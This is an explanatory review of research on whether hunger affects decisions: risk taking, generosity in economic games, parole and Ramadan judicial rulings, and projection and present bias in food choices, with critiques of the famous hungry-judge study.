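Chance may explain much of the rest. In a small experiment, an effect has to look large to be statistically significant, so significant results tend to overestimate the effect. A small experiment can also easily miss a real effect and give a null result. The effect Levy and colleagues found on money gambles was about 0.25 standard deviations of the change in people's choices between sessions. An experiment with 37 people would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three, and a reliable test would need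 about 130 people.

The studies that found no effect may have had too few people to detect a small one. Geysen et al. calculated that 33 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35. If this means 0.35 standard deviations, the usual formula for testing the same people twice gives about 66. Howard et al. and van Swieten et al. planned for an effect of 0.25, which on the scale normally used for their type of calculation means a difference of about half a standard deviation.

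These three experiments each tested 30 to 37 people, so they could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. In Levy and colleagues' data, that would be a change of about seven percentage points in how often people gambled. Hunger could have changed risk taking by three or four points in either direction without any of the three experiments detecting it.

Orquin and colleagues' meta-analysis sets a tighter limit on how much hunger could increase risk taking for money and other non-food rewards. The top of its range is a correlation of 0.04, which corresponds to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But it combines hunger with sugary drinks and other ways of changing blood glucose, and the studies' results vary more than chance alone would explain. It is also less able to rule out that hunger makes people more cautious. A small increase in risk taking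 for food is still plausible, and none of the three null experiments offered people food to gamble for.

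## Are hungry people more selfish, and are hungry judges harsher?

The gamblers in those experiments risked only their own winnings, but many decisions also affect other people. Most people expect hunger to make them less generous. Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues (2019) asked 197 people about this online for *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*. Of these, 79% said that people are more selfish when hungry, and 62% said that they themselves are.

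Hungry people might plausibly be more selfish, since someone short of one resource might hold on to the others, but the earlier experiments that Häusser and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, people who had gone without food were less willing to give to charity, and in another, people who had just eaten an energy bar were more willing. A third found no effect of hunger on giving, and March and colleagues later found none using a charity task. There is also some evidence that people with low blood glucose support social welfare more. Perhaps hungry people are less willing to share what they have but more supportive of rules that make everyone share.

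### Deciding alone and deciding together

Häusser and colleagues ran four studies with 795 students in Germany. In the first two, everyone stopped eating at 10 p.m. and came to the laboratory the next day, where the researchers fed a randomly chosen group. In the first study, the fed group ate two chocolate puddings, supposedly as a tasting experiment. In the second, which started later in the day, the fed group had grape juice, glucose and buns. The hungry students in that study then rated their hunger at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for those who had eaten, and had blood glucose a third lower.

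The other two studies used people's ordinary hunger. In one, the researchers asked 267 students in lectures how hungry they were. In the other, they approached 363 people outside a university cafeteria, some before lunch and some after. Hunger ratings averaged 7.7 before lunch and 1.8 after, a bigger gap than in either laboratory study.

In some tasks, one person alone decided what everyone got. In one of these, the *dictator game*, a student divided €6, or ten packs of nuts and dried fruit, with a stranger. A selfish person has no reason to give the stranger anything.

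In other tasks, the result depended on several people's choices. In the *ultimatum game*, a student offers a stranger part of €10, and if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish student might still offer nearly half to avoid a refusal.

The *public goods game* had three players, who each received €8 in the first study. They could keep the money or put some of it into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each euro in the pool therefore returned 50 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. If all three gave everything, each ended up with €12. But if one player kept her €8 while the other two gave theirs, she ended up with €16 and they with €8 each.

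In the *stag hunt*, two players each chose "hare", which paid €1 for certain, or "stag", which paid €2.50 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. A player who cares only about money should choose stag if she thinks the other player is more than 40% likely to do the same. So this game measures trust at least as much as generosity.

| Task | Hungry | Fed |
|---|---|---|
| **One person decides** | | |
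| Dictator game, money given from €6 | €2.60 | €2.67 |
| Dictator game, packs of food given from 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Willing to help in a later study without pay | 45% | 47% |
| Left the next person a free choice of object | 73% | 77% |
| **Several people's choices matter** | | |
| Public goods game, given from €8 | €4.52 | €3.74 |
| Public goods game, given from €10 | €5.73 | €6.04 |
| Ultimatum game, offered from €10 | €4.49 | €4.76 |
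| Stag hunt, chose stag | 97% | 81% |

None of these differences was reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The difference that came closest was in the stag hunt, where the hungry students cooperated *more*.

The researchers also scored people's generosity by how they divided imaginary sums of money. Hungry students scored slightly lower in the second study, but people on their way to lunch scored almost the same as people coming back from it.

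When Häusser and colleagues pooled the tasks in which one person decided the outcome, hunger reduced generosity by 0.11 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.22. In the dictator game, that would mean giving about 14 cents less out of €6. The range is probably too narrow, because the calculation seems to treat several answers from the same person as if they came from different people. In the pooled tasks where the outcome depended on several people's choices, hungry people cooperated slightly more, by 0.08 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from 0.30 more to 0.14 less.

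Häusser and colleagues suggest that hungry people may feel more selfish but hold back because they know others can respond. This would explain why hunger had no clear effect in the ultimatum game. But hunger also barely mattered in the dictator game, where the stranger couldn't respond, so this explanation isn't really needed.

The food version of the dictator game may understate the effect of hunger. People on their way into a cafeteria were about to eat lunch, so they would have had little need for a pack of nuts. In another experiment that Häusser and colleagues cite, hungry people cheated more to win a snack but not to win money. Hunger might therefore make people more selfish about food when they can't easily get any elsewhere.

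People greatly overestimate how much hunger reduces generosity. Häusser and colleagues told online participants that students had given away an average of €2.67 after lunch, and paid them a bonus for guessing the average before lunch. The participants guessed €1.96, a drop of 71 cents, when the real drop was 7 cents. Being asked may have led them to expect a difference, but most also said that hunger makes people less helpful and less cooperative.

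### Eight judges and two food breaks

This widespread belief may help explain why a study of Israeli parole boards is so famous. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Most prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted another change, such as the removal of a tracking device. The judges spent about six minutes on each case and took two breaks a day, one for a sandwich and fruit in the late morning and one for lunch.

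Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. That share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the food break. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues accounted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan.

They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusing a request did seem easier. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision, typically by about a month.

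Danziger and colleagues didn't record how hungry the judges felt, when they had eaten before work or what their blood glucose was. Every break involved both food and rest, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which mattered, or whether the break simply improved the judges' mood.

Some of their results fit tiredness better than hunger. When they analyzed the number of cases since the break together with the minutes spent on them, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. Hunger should depend on time instead, although the two measures were too closely related to separate with much confidence. The first break also came after an average of about eight cases, or less than 50 minutes of deliberation, which is very little time for hunger to change a judge's decisions so much.

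### Who came last?

The order of the cases, rather than any change in the judges, may explain the drop. If prisoners with weaker cases tended to appear later in a session, even a judge who never tired would grant fewer requests towards the end.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard made this objection in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes their findings. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, these prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The two researchers also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

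If a session starts with six prisoners who have lawyers and ends with three who don't, then at these rates the share of favourable rulings would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judge became no harsher. That drop is substantial but much smaller than the one from 65% to nearly zero, so the absence of lawyers can't be the whole explanation.

Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and food breaks still predicted the rulings after they accounted for lawyers. They also denied that the prison a case came from determined its place in the order, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. They didn't report how much the effect shrank once they included lawyers, as Chatziathanasiou points out, and an effect can shrink a lot and still be statistically significant.

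### Cases that don't fit before lunch

Another possibility is that judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so this habit would push those rulings into the next session. Glöckner (2016) tested the idea in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* by simulating a judge who decides every case on its merits and never gets tired or hungry.

His simulated judge works for up to 60 minutes and takes a break if the next case won't fit. As in the parole data, 36% of cases deserve a favourable ruling, and these take longer on average. Suppose the judge has five minutes left and the next case is equally likely to be any one of 100:

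| | Fits into five minutes | Has to wait until after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves a favourable ruling | 4 | 32 |
| Deserves an unfavourable ruling | 29 | 35 |
| Share favourable | 12% | 48% |

If the next case fits before the break, it has only a 12% chance of a favourable ruling. If it doesn't, it becomes the first case after the break and has a 48% chance. The rate of favourable rulings therefore drops before the break and jumps after it, even though the judge's standards never change.

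Judges can time their breaks to avoid starting a long case only if they have some idea of how long it will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replies that a thick file, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer could have given them a rough idea. When he removed this knowledge from his simulation, the drop in favourable rulings disappeared. A drop of about 15 percentage points returned when he copied two features of the original study. Its graph left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which were more likely to be long, favourable ones, and each ruling tended to resemble the one before.

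Glöckner estimates that planning and these features of the data could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. These factors don't easily explain why judges were so lenient at the very start of the day, when they were less likely to have a long case left over from the previous session. He accepts that tiredness may have contributed, but thinks its effect was small at best.

### Too large to be hunger?

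The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in Nautilus that psychologists should dismiss the finding because the effect is impossibly large. Glöckner had calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations, about the same as the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. If hunger affected the mind this much, Lakens says, there would be "minor chaos every day at 11:45 a.m." Surgeons would avoid operating before lunch, and people would already know about the effect without a study. He adds that people tend to be less alert after lunch, when the judges were most lenient.

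Controlled experiments support his doubts. Glöckner cites a test of Baumeister's ego depletion theory in 23 laboratories with 2,142 people. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with no effect.

But Lakens's argument only rules out hunger or tiredness as the cause of the *whole* drop. If the order of cases and the judges' planning caused most of it, the remainder could be small enough to be psychological. The figure of 1.96 also relies on the last few cases in a session, for which there were few rulings. Danziger and colleagues note that the drop is about 45 points, not 65, if they plot only the first 80% of cases in each session. By Glöckner's method of conversion, that smaller drop, from 65% to 20%, is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is still very large.

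### New rulings from the same boards

Two of the original researchers later studied new data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 parole requests, including those at the end of each session. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30%. By the same conversion, that is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, about a third of the original effect.

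The new data confirm that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer. Prisoners with lawyers were also 18 percentage points more likely to get parole than those without, in otherwise similar cases. But the decline remained when Meier and colleagues adjusted for lawyers in several ways. They also found little support for Glöckner's explanation. Late cases took about as long as early ones, and the decline persisted, though smaller, when they left out either the first three or the last three cases of each session.

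It's still unclear how random the order of the hearings was. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. In the newer paper, officials say that the prison service set the order at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times can't have determined the order for everyone.

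Another new finding is that prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison after their release. Meier and colleagues think this is because judges refused them parole and the extra time in prison did them harm. Their estimate implies that parole reduces a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, even though only half of the prisoners who served their full term returned. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be as small as 13 points. But the pattern would also make sense if the prisoners who appeared later already tended to be more likely to reoffend, for reasons the case files didn't record. This is a reason for caution, because some of the late refusals may then have reflected real differences between prisoners.

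Meier and colleagues don't claim that hunger caused the decline, and list tiredness and mood as other possibilities. The parole data therefore give some evidence that a prisoner's place in the queue matters, but almost none about hunger. Some writers have still used the "hungry judge" to argue for AI in courts. Chatziathanasiou objects that such doubtful evidence exaggerates the courts' failings and skews the comparison with software that may also be biased.

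### Judges who fast for Ramadan

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily Ramadan fast was longer. Observant Muslims don't eat or drink from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, so this is the opposite of what we might expect if hunger made judges harsher.

Mehmood and colleagues compared longer Ramadan fasts with shorter ones. Comparing Ramadan with other months wouldn't show that fasting was responsible, because many other things change during Ramadan. The Islamic calendar follows the moon, so Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year and moves through the seasons. When it falls in summer, the fast is longer in Kupwara, in the far north of India, than in Tirunelveli, near the southern tip, and in winter the reverse is true. The difference can reach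 two hours on a given day.

This helps rule out simpler explanations. If judges in the north were always more lenient, they would acquit more people in winter as well. If long days made judges lenient, the effect would appear outside Ramadan too. Courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so Muslim judges shouldn't receive more defendants who deserve acquittal. Non-Muslim judges serve as a comparison because they experience the same season without fasting.

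| | Cases | Change in acquittals per extra hour of fasting | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Muslim judges | 3,849 | +4.2 points | +0.1 to +8.3 |
| Pakistan, non-Muslim judges | 1,997 | +1.2 points | −4.3 to +6.7 |
| India, Muslim judges | 19,995 | +6.7 points | −0.5 to +14.0 |
| India, non-Muslim judges | 352,057 | +3.2 points | −1.2 to +7.7 |

Mehmood and colleagues describe their sample as roughly half a million cases, but Muslim judges decided only about 24,000 of the cases in the main analysis. The result for India could be due to chance. Acquittals by non-Muslim judges rose too, which weakens the comparison between the groups. The gap between the two groups is about 3 points in Pakistan and 3.5 in India, with margins of error of roughly 6 and 8 points if we treat the groups as independent.

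The effect is larger in a simpler comparison of Ramadan with other months. Muslim judges in India acquitted about 20 percentage points more often during Ramadan, while non-Muslim judges showed no such change. This is evidence that Ramadan affects judges' decisions, but the cause may not be the hours without food.

The extra leniency doesn't seem to have made the decisions worse. In the Indian data, acquitted defendants were no more likely to face new charges if a Muslim judge had decided their case during a longer fast. Higher courts also overturned fewer of these judges' decisions. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that judges took on fewer cases or delayed them more.

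The researchers leave open why acquittals rose during Ramadan. The fast may remind judges of mercy. In *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), one of the researchers compares the clemency of Ramadan to the spirit of Christmas. Judges in Pakistan told Mehmood that "we are too lenient" during the month. The researchers also suggest that fasting may improve mood, memory and thinking.

Comparing longer and shorter fasts can't separate these explanations from hunger. A longer fast also means more hours without water and a shorter night, with less time to eat, pray and sleep before dawn. It may also feel like a greater act of devotion. In addition, Mehmood and colleagues inferred each judge's religion from the judge's name and didn't know whether the judge was fasting.

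Hunger also seems an unlikely explanation because a longer fast adds little time without food before a morning hearing. When a fast is an hour longer, dawn comes about half an hour earlier and sunset about half an hour later. A judge who hears a case at eleven in the morning has therefore gone only about half an hour longer without food. The other half hour comes in the evening, probably after the court has closed. It's hard to see how an extra half hour without food could raise the acquittal rate by four to seven percentage points.

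In India, Muslim judges also remained more lenient for several months after Ramadan, although these estimates are imprecise. Hunger can't explain the lasting leniency, because the judges were no longer fasting.

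## Can people foresee what they will want when their hunger changes?

People expect hunger to make others much less generous than it really does, but they seem to underestimate how much it will change their own appetite. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) describe someone who announces after a huge dinner that she will skip breakfast, then eats it as usual. She must have known that she would get hungry again, but on a full stomach she couldn't imagine wanting food. Such mistakes matter because people choose much of their food in advance, when they shop, order or pack a lunch.

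### A snack for next week

Read and van Leeuwen tested 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, a hospital and several shops. Each person chose a free snack, which the researchers said they would deliver in a week at a stated time of day. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas. The unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and *borrelnoten*, which are nuts in a crunchy coating.

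A week later, the researchers came back and asked people which snack they wanted now, without mentioning the earlier choice. Some felt they should stick to it, but the researchers told them they could have whatever they liked.

Each visit took place either right after lunch, when people should have been full, or late in the afternoon, when they should have been hungry. This made four groups of 50. The table shows how many people in each group chose an unhealthy snack. (The last column follows from the numbers who changed their minds.)

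| State when choosing ahead | State when eating | Unhealthy, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Fed | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Fed | 42% | 82% |
| Fed | Fed | 26% | 70% |

When people chose a snack for the following week, their current hunger affected what they picked. For a late afternoon, 78% of the hungry people chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. For after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. People also took their future hunger into account. Both groups chose unhealthy snacks more often for the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, than for after lunch.

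People in every group also switched towards unhealthy snacks when the time came. Depending on the group, 62% to 82% of those who had planned to have fruit changed to an unhealthy snack, while at most 8% of those who had planned to have an unhealthy snack changed to fruit.

Changes in hunger can't explain most of this switching. The people in the bottom row had just eaten on both visits, yet their share of unhealthy snacks rose from 26% to 70%, the largest rise of any group. So the experiment's two results need different explanations.

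Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. Office workers are probably more tired at five o'clock than at one, so tiredness may have contributed to the first result.

### The empathy gap

Loewenstein attributes the first result to an *empathy gap*, a difficulty in imagining what one will want in a different visceral state. He compares it to the difficulty of understanding another person's feelings. In a cold-to-hot gap, someone who is calm or well fed underestimates how much she will want something once she is aroused or hungry. In a hot-to-cold gap, someone who is aroused or hungry underestimates how much her desire will fade, as when a very hungry diner orders more than she can eat.

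Loewenstein and two colleagues found a cold-to-hot gap for curiosity. They let people choose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who chose after the questions had made them curious.

In the snack experiment, we can measure each gap by comparing people who chose for the same future state. Among those who would be hungry, people who were full when they chose picked unhealthy snacks 22 percentage points less often than people who were hungry (the cold-to-hot gap). Among those who would be full, people who were hungry when they chose picked them 16 points more often than people who were full (the hot-to-cold gap). Read and van Leeuwen put the two gaps at 30 and 36 points, but they compared people in the same present state who were choosing for different future states.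 Those figures measure how much people adjusted for the change in hunger rather than how far that adjustment fell short.

### A formula for projection bias

Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the empathy gap into a formula. They assume that people know the direction in which their wants will change but underestimate the size of the change. A person's prediction therefore falls somewhere between what she will want and what she wants now:

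predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility in the present state

The parameter α measures the strength of the bias on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a person predicts her future wants perfectly, and at 1, she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to Anna when she is hungry and 4 when she is fed, while an apple is worth 6 to her in both states. After lunch, she chooses a snack for five o'clock, when she will be hungry. If α is 0.5, she predicts that the chocolate will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so she chooses it. If α is 0.8, she predicts 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so she chooses the apple. The table also shows the reverse case, in which she is hungry and chooses for a time when she will be fed.

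| | True value of chocolate when she eats | Predicted value, α = 0.5 | Predicted value, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed now, hungry later | 10 | 7 (takes chocolate) | 5.2 (takes apple) |
| Hungry now, fed later | 4 | 7 (takes chocolate) | 8.8 (takes chocolate) |

With α at 0.5, Anna underestimates how much she will want chocolate when she orders after lunch, but she still chooses the snack she will want. When she orders hungry, the same bias leads her to choose chocolate for a time when she will prefer an apple. So a bias that is equally strong in both directions can cause mistakes in only one. With these numbers, Anna makes a mistake if α is above one third when she is hungry, or above two thirds when she has eaten.

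Projection bias can lead to *dynamic inconsistency*, in which people plan one choice for a later time but make another when that time comes, even though they have learned nothing new. With α at 0.8, Anna plans after lunch to eat the apple, but at five o'clock she wants the chocolate. In the model, she doesn't foresee this change. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people may know their general tendency, such as buying too much when they shop hungry, and still misjudge what they will want on each occasion.

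The formula also doesn't specify which mistake the person makes. Anna might underestimate how hungry she will be, or she might know how hungry she will be but underestimate how much it will change what she wants. Loewenstein and colleagues assume the second, but say that assuming the first would make little difference to their results.

In one experiment, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people how much they would enjoy spaghetti for breakfast. Hungrier people expected to enjoy it more if they had to do another mental task at the same time, but hunger made no difference among people who could concentrate. Perhaps people start from what they want now and then correct for how their hunger will change, which takes effort.

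### Bidding for tomorrow's chocolate

Later researchers controlled hunger more directly. Bendrick (2012), in *Economic Experiments on Impulsive Urges, Control, and Irrationality*, describes an experiment she ran with Urs Fischbacher on 104 people in Konstanz. They asked participants not to eat after 1 pm and started the experiment at 4:15 pm. Half the participants, chosen at random, found a pretzel at their desk, which they could eat, and the other half found a pen.

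Everyone then bid for a box of fine chocolates. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so people did best by bidding exactly what the box was worth to them. The winner would collect the chocolates at 4 pm on another day, so hunger during the auction shouldn't have affected the bids.

The hungry group bid €1.38 on average, 58% more than the pretzel group's €0.87. Much of the difference arose because 15 people in the pretzel group bid nothing, compared with 5 in the hungry group. Ten people did not eat any of their pretzel, which probably made the difference smaller.

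Bendrick and Fischbacher varied people's hunger only at the time of bidding. Fisher and Rangel (2013), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, also varied it at the time of eating. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The two errors are nearly the same size, which fits a single α for both directions.

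The errors in people's predictions came from how tasty they expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run “Hot” and “Cold”*. How healthy they thought the food was didn't appear to matter. March and Gluth's participants also gave taste more weight when hungry, so people may carry that extra weight into their predictions.

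Even small children seem to project their present state onto the future. Bendrick describes an experiment in which preschoolers chose between water and pretzels for the next day. Children who had just eaten pretzels, and were presumably thirsty, were more likely to choose water than children who had not.

These experiments make the first result of the Amsterdam study fairly secure. Present hunger affects what people choose for a later time, and the effect appears when researchers assign hunger at random.

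### Why plans fail when hunger stays the same

Projection bias can't explain why so many people in Amsterdam abandoned fruit. Among those who were hungry on the first visit and full on the second, the share who chose an unhealthy snack rose from 42% to 82%, and nobody switched to fruit. Projection bias predicts that some of them would have switched to fruit, because they would have overestimated on the first visit how much they would want an unhealthy snack on the second.

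Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits and costs. In the usual model, people multiply all later ones by a number below 1, called β. Suppose Anna's β is 0.5. An apple gives her 25 units of benefit when she eats it and 200 later through better health, while chocolate gives her 100 immediately and 100 later.

| | Apple | Chocolate |
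|---|---|---|
| Choosing now | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
| Choosing a week ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

When Anna chooses a snack a week ahead, the pleasure of eating it and the effect on her health both lie in the future, so β halves the value of both and she plans to have the apple. When the snacks are in front of her, β halves only the value of the later health benefits, and she takes the chocolate.

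This reversal requires a reward's value to drop unusually steeply at the start of a delay. If Anna instead discounted the future by the same percentage every day, a week's delay would shrink both totals in the same proportion, and she would still prefer the same snack. The discounting curve in the research on patience has this steep early drop, so it can produce reversals too.

People can show present bias even when they know what they will want later. The people who were hungry on both visits could tell from their own appetite what they would want, but they still planned to eat more fruit than they did. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the craving is, but they demand self-control only of their future selves.

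Plans still seemed to have some influence. Among people who were full on the second visit, 82% of those who had planned while hungry took an unhealthy snack, compared with 70% of those who had planned while full. The second group had planned to eat more fruit, and some stuck to that plan. Read and van Leeuwen conclude that planning to eat well may be worthwhile even if one will probably break the plan, although they noticed the difference between the groups only after seeing the data.

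People may not always switch towards unhealthy food. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, analysed 3,666 lunch choices in a college canteen and found no time inconsistency at the level of whole meals. Diners seemed to balance healthier dishes with less healthy ones. A free snack from a stranger is a different kind of choice, since people may see it as a treat outside their usual diet.

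### Foreseeing a want and disapproving of it

Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, suggest that a fed person who orders fruit for a hungry afternoon may know she will want chocolate, and order the fruit because she disapproves. They call this a *sympathy* gap, since she understands the later want but does not agree with it. Their account questions the assumption, made so far in this section, that she is trying to please her hungry self and guesses wrong. If they are right, researchers who surprise her with a second choice undo her attempt to control herself and record the outcome as a failed prediction.

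Krügel and Uhl illustrate such conflicts with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. As a boy, he decided to toughen himself like a polar explorer by sleeping with one less blanket. At night he woke up cold and swore to put the blanket back the next day. But the next evening he was warm and left it off. He may have forgotten what the cold felt like, or he may have remembered and thought he should put up with it.

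They also argue that people are unlikely to keep mispredicting what they will want when the same situation recurs. Someone who repeatedly orders salad for the next day's lunch, and each time wishes she had ordered meat, should eventually learn that she will want meat. If she still orders salad after that, she is no longer mispredicting what she will want.

This argument is somewhat persuasive for hunger, which people experience every day. But people can know about a bias and still be unable to correct it in the moment. Advice against shopping while hungry is common, yet the hungry bidders in Konstanz still offered more for chocolates they couldn't have until another day.

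An experiment with smokers offers Krügel and Uhl more support. Michael Sayette and colleagues asked smokers how much money they would want in return for delaying a cigarette by five minutes at a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who had just smoked asked for less than smokers who were already craving, but both groups predicted the strength of their later urge about equally well. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the smokers who had just smoked understood the craving and didn't want to give in to it. These smokers may instead have correctly predicted that they would rate their urge as strong, but not what it would be like to act under an urge that strong.

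Fisher and Rangel's results seem to favour misprediction, rather than disapproval of snacking, as the reason full people bid too little. If disapproval were the reason, we might expect the error to depend on how healthy the food was, and it apparently didn't. People can disapprove of a snack for other reasons, though, such as its price.

### Would people bind themselves?

Offering to make the first choice binding would help to separate the two readings. Suppose Anna, after lunch, orders an apple for five o'clock next Monday. If she thinks she will still want it then, she gains nothing from a binding order and loses some flexibility. If she expects to want chocolate and disapproves of that, a binding order would prevent her from switching. So if she refuses the offer and later switches to chocolate, she probably mispredicted what she would want, and if she accepts it, she probably expected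 to want chocolate.

But accepting wouldn't prove that fed Anna disagrees with hungry Anna. She may know that she takes chocolate whenever it is within reach, even on a full stomach, as many people in Amsterdam did. In that case she would be protecting herself against present bias, not hunger. Researchers therefore need to rule out present bias, for example by asking people about an occasion that is still some time off, both when they are hungry and when they are fed, so that neither choice involves an immediate temptation.

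*Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap* (Uhl, 2011) used a design of this kind, with sleepiness in place of hunger. Students in Jena had to collect their payment from a laboratory between 6 and 9 am. Those who arrived in the first 15 minutes got €16.90, and the payment fell by 80 cents for every 15 minutes after that. The students chose their arrival time online twice, two weeks and one week before the collection day. They made one choice between 5:30 and 6 am, when they were presumably sleepy, and the other between 10:30 and 11 am, when they were presumably rested.

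Before the first choice, the students learned when they would make the second. They then decided whether a random draw would give the first choice an 80% chance of applying and the second 20%, or the reverse. Of the students who finished, 52% of those who began rested and 62% of those who began sleepy gave their first choice the 80% chance, even though this left them less able to respond to new information.

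Uhl looked for mispredictions among the students who had given their second choice more weight, since they apparently didn't expect to disagree with it. Those who went from rested to sleepy chose almost the same arrival time both times, so he found no cold-to-hot gap. Those who went from sleepy to rested moved their arrival forward by about eight minutes on average, which suggests a hot-to-cold gap.

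Both findings are tentative. The hot-to-cold gap comes from 19 students and only just reached statistical significance, and 41% of the students assigned to start with the sleepy session dropped out. The missing cold-to-hot gap is even harder to interpret, because sleepiness barely changed the choices of students who started out rested. At least half the students in each group picked the earliest and best-paid slot, so there was little change for them to mispredict. The 52% who chose to bind themselves is also close to the 50% we would expect if students had chosen at random. However, the rested students who bound themselves planned to arrive earlier than those who didn't, as we would expect if they were protecting an ambitious plan.

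Krügel and Uhl later found, in another experiment on early rising, that people valued early-morning sleep differently depending on whether they were rested, and that the passage of time alone couldn't explain this. In *Choices with Delayed Consequences*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) also describe a field experiment in which people could commit themselves in advance. They conclude that people aren't willing to ignore what they want at the time of the decision.

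This makes it more plausible that some of the fed people in Amsterdam chose fruit because they disapproved of what they would want later. But I doubt disapproval explains much of the hot-to-cold gap, because a hungry person who orders a Mars bar for after lunch would have to foresee that she will prefer an apple by then and think she ought to have the Mars bar anyway. It seems more likely that she can't imagine not wanting the candy.

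## Can one stable utility function describe a person who is sometimes hungry?

Even if Anna could foresee perfectly what she will want, she would still want an apple after lunch and chocolate at five o'clock. No fixed ranking of the two snacks produces both choices. The standard way to keep the stable utility maximiser is state-dependent utility, which economists write as u(c, s), where *c* is the outcome and *s* is the state in which the person receives it. With the values from the earlier snack example, Anna's function looks like this:

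| | Fed | Hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 6 | 6 |
| Chocolate | 4 | 10 |

After lunch, Anna takes the apple because its utility to her is 6 and the chocolate's is 4. At five o'clock, when she is hungry, she takes the chocolate because its utility is now 10 and the apple's is still 6. One unchanging function describes both choices because it assigns a utility to each food at each level of hunger, and those four numbers stay the same all day.

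*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives an example that looks harder to reconcile with a stable utility function. A diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. If she had made all three choices in the same state, no assignment of utilities could fit them. But her state changed between the choices, so each one reflects the utilities she assigns in a different state.

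In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, arguing that economists should treat people's basic tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. On their account, people want underlying things that goods help to produce. Someone who keeps buying new clothes may have wanted social distinction all along, while the clothes that provide it have changed. Likewise, Anna may always want the same mix of pleasure, health and relief from hunger, but chocolate provides more relief at five o'clock than at two. Keramati and Gutkin's model also keeps its formula for drive fixed while the value of a meal changes.

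Stigler and Becker's case for assuming stable tastes was mainly practical. An economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste tends to stop there, while one who assumes stable tastes keeps looking for a change in prices, incomes or circumstances. That is a good reason to try a stable function first, but it doesn't show that Anna's tastes are stable.

### A defence that could fit anything

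Suppose Anna takes chocolate on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday, though she is equally hungry both days. An economist could add a "Wednesday" state in which apples are worth more to her. With enough states, the utility function u(c, s) can fit any choices.

If Anna chooses between an apple and chocolate on ten occasions, there are 1,024 possible sequences. Leaving out ties, a utility function without states allows only two of them, all apples or all chocolate. A function with two states, fed and hungry, allows four if a researcher records her state each time. If every occasion has its own state, the function allows all 1,024, so none of her choices could count against it.

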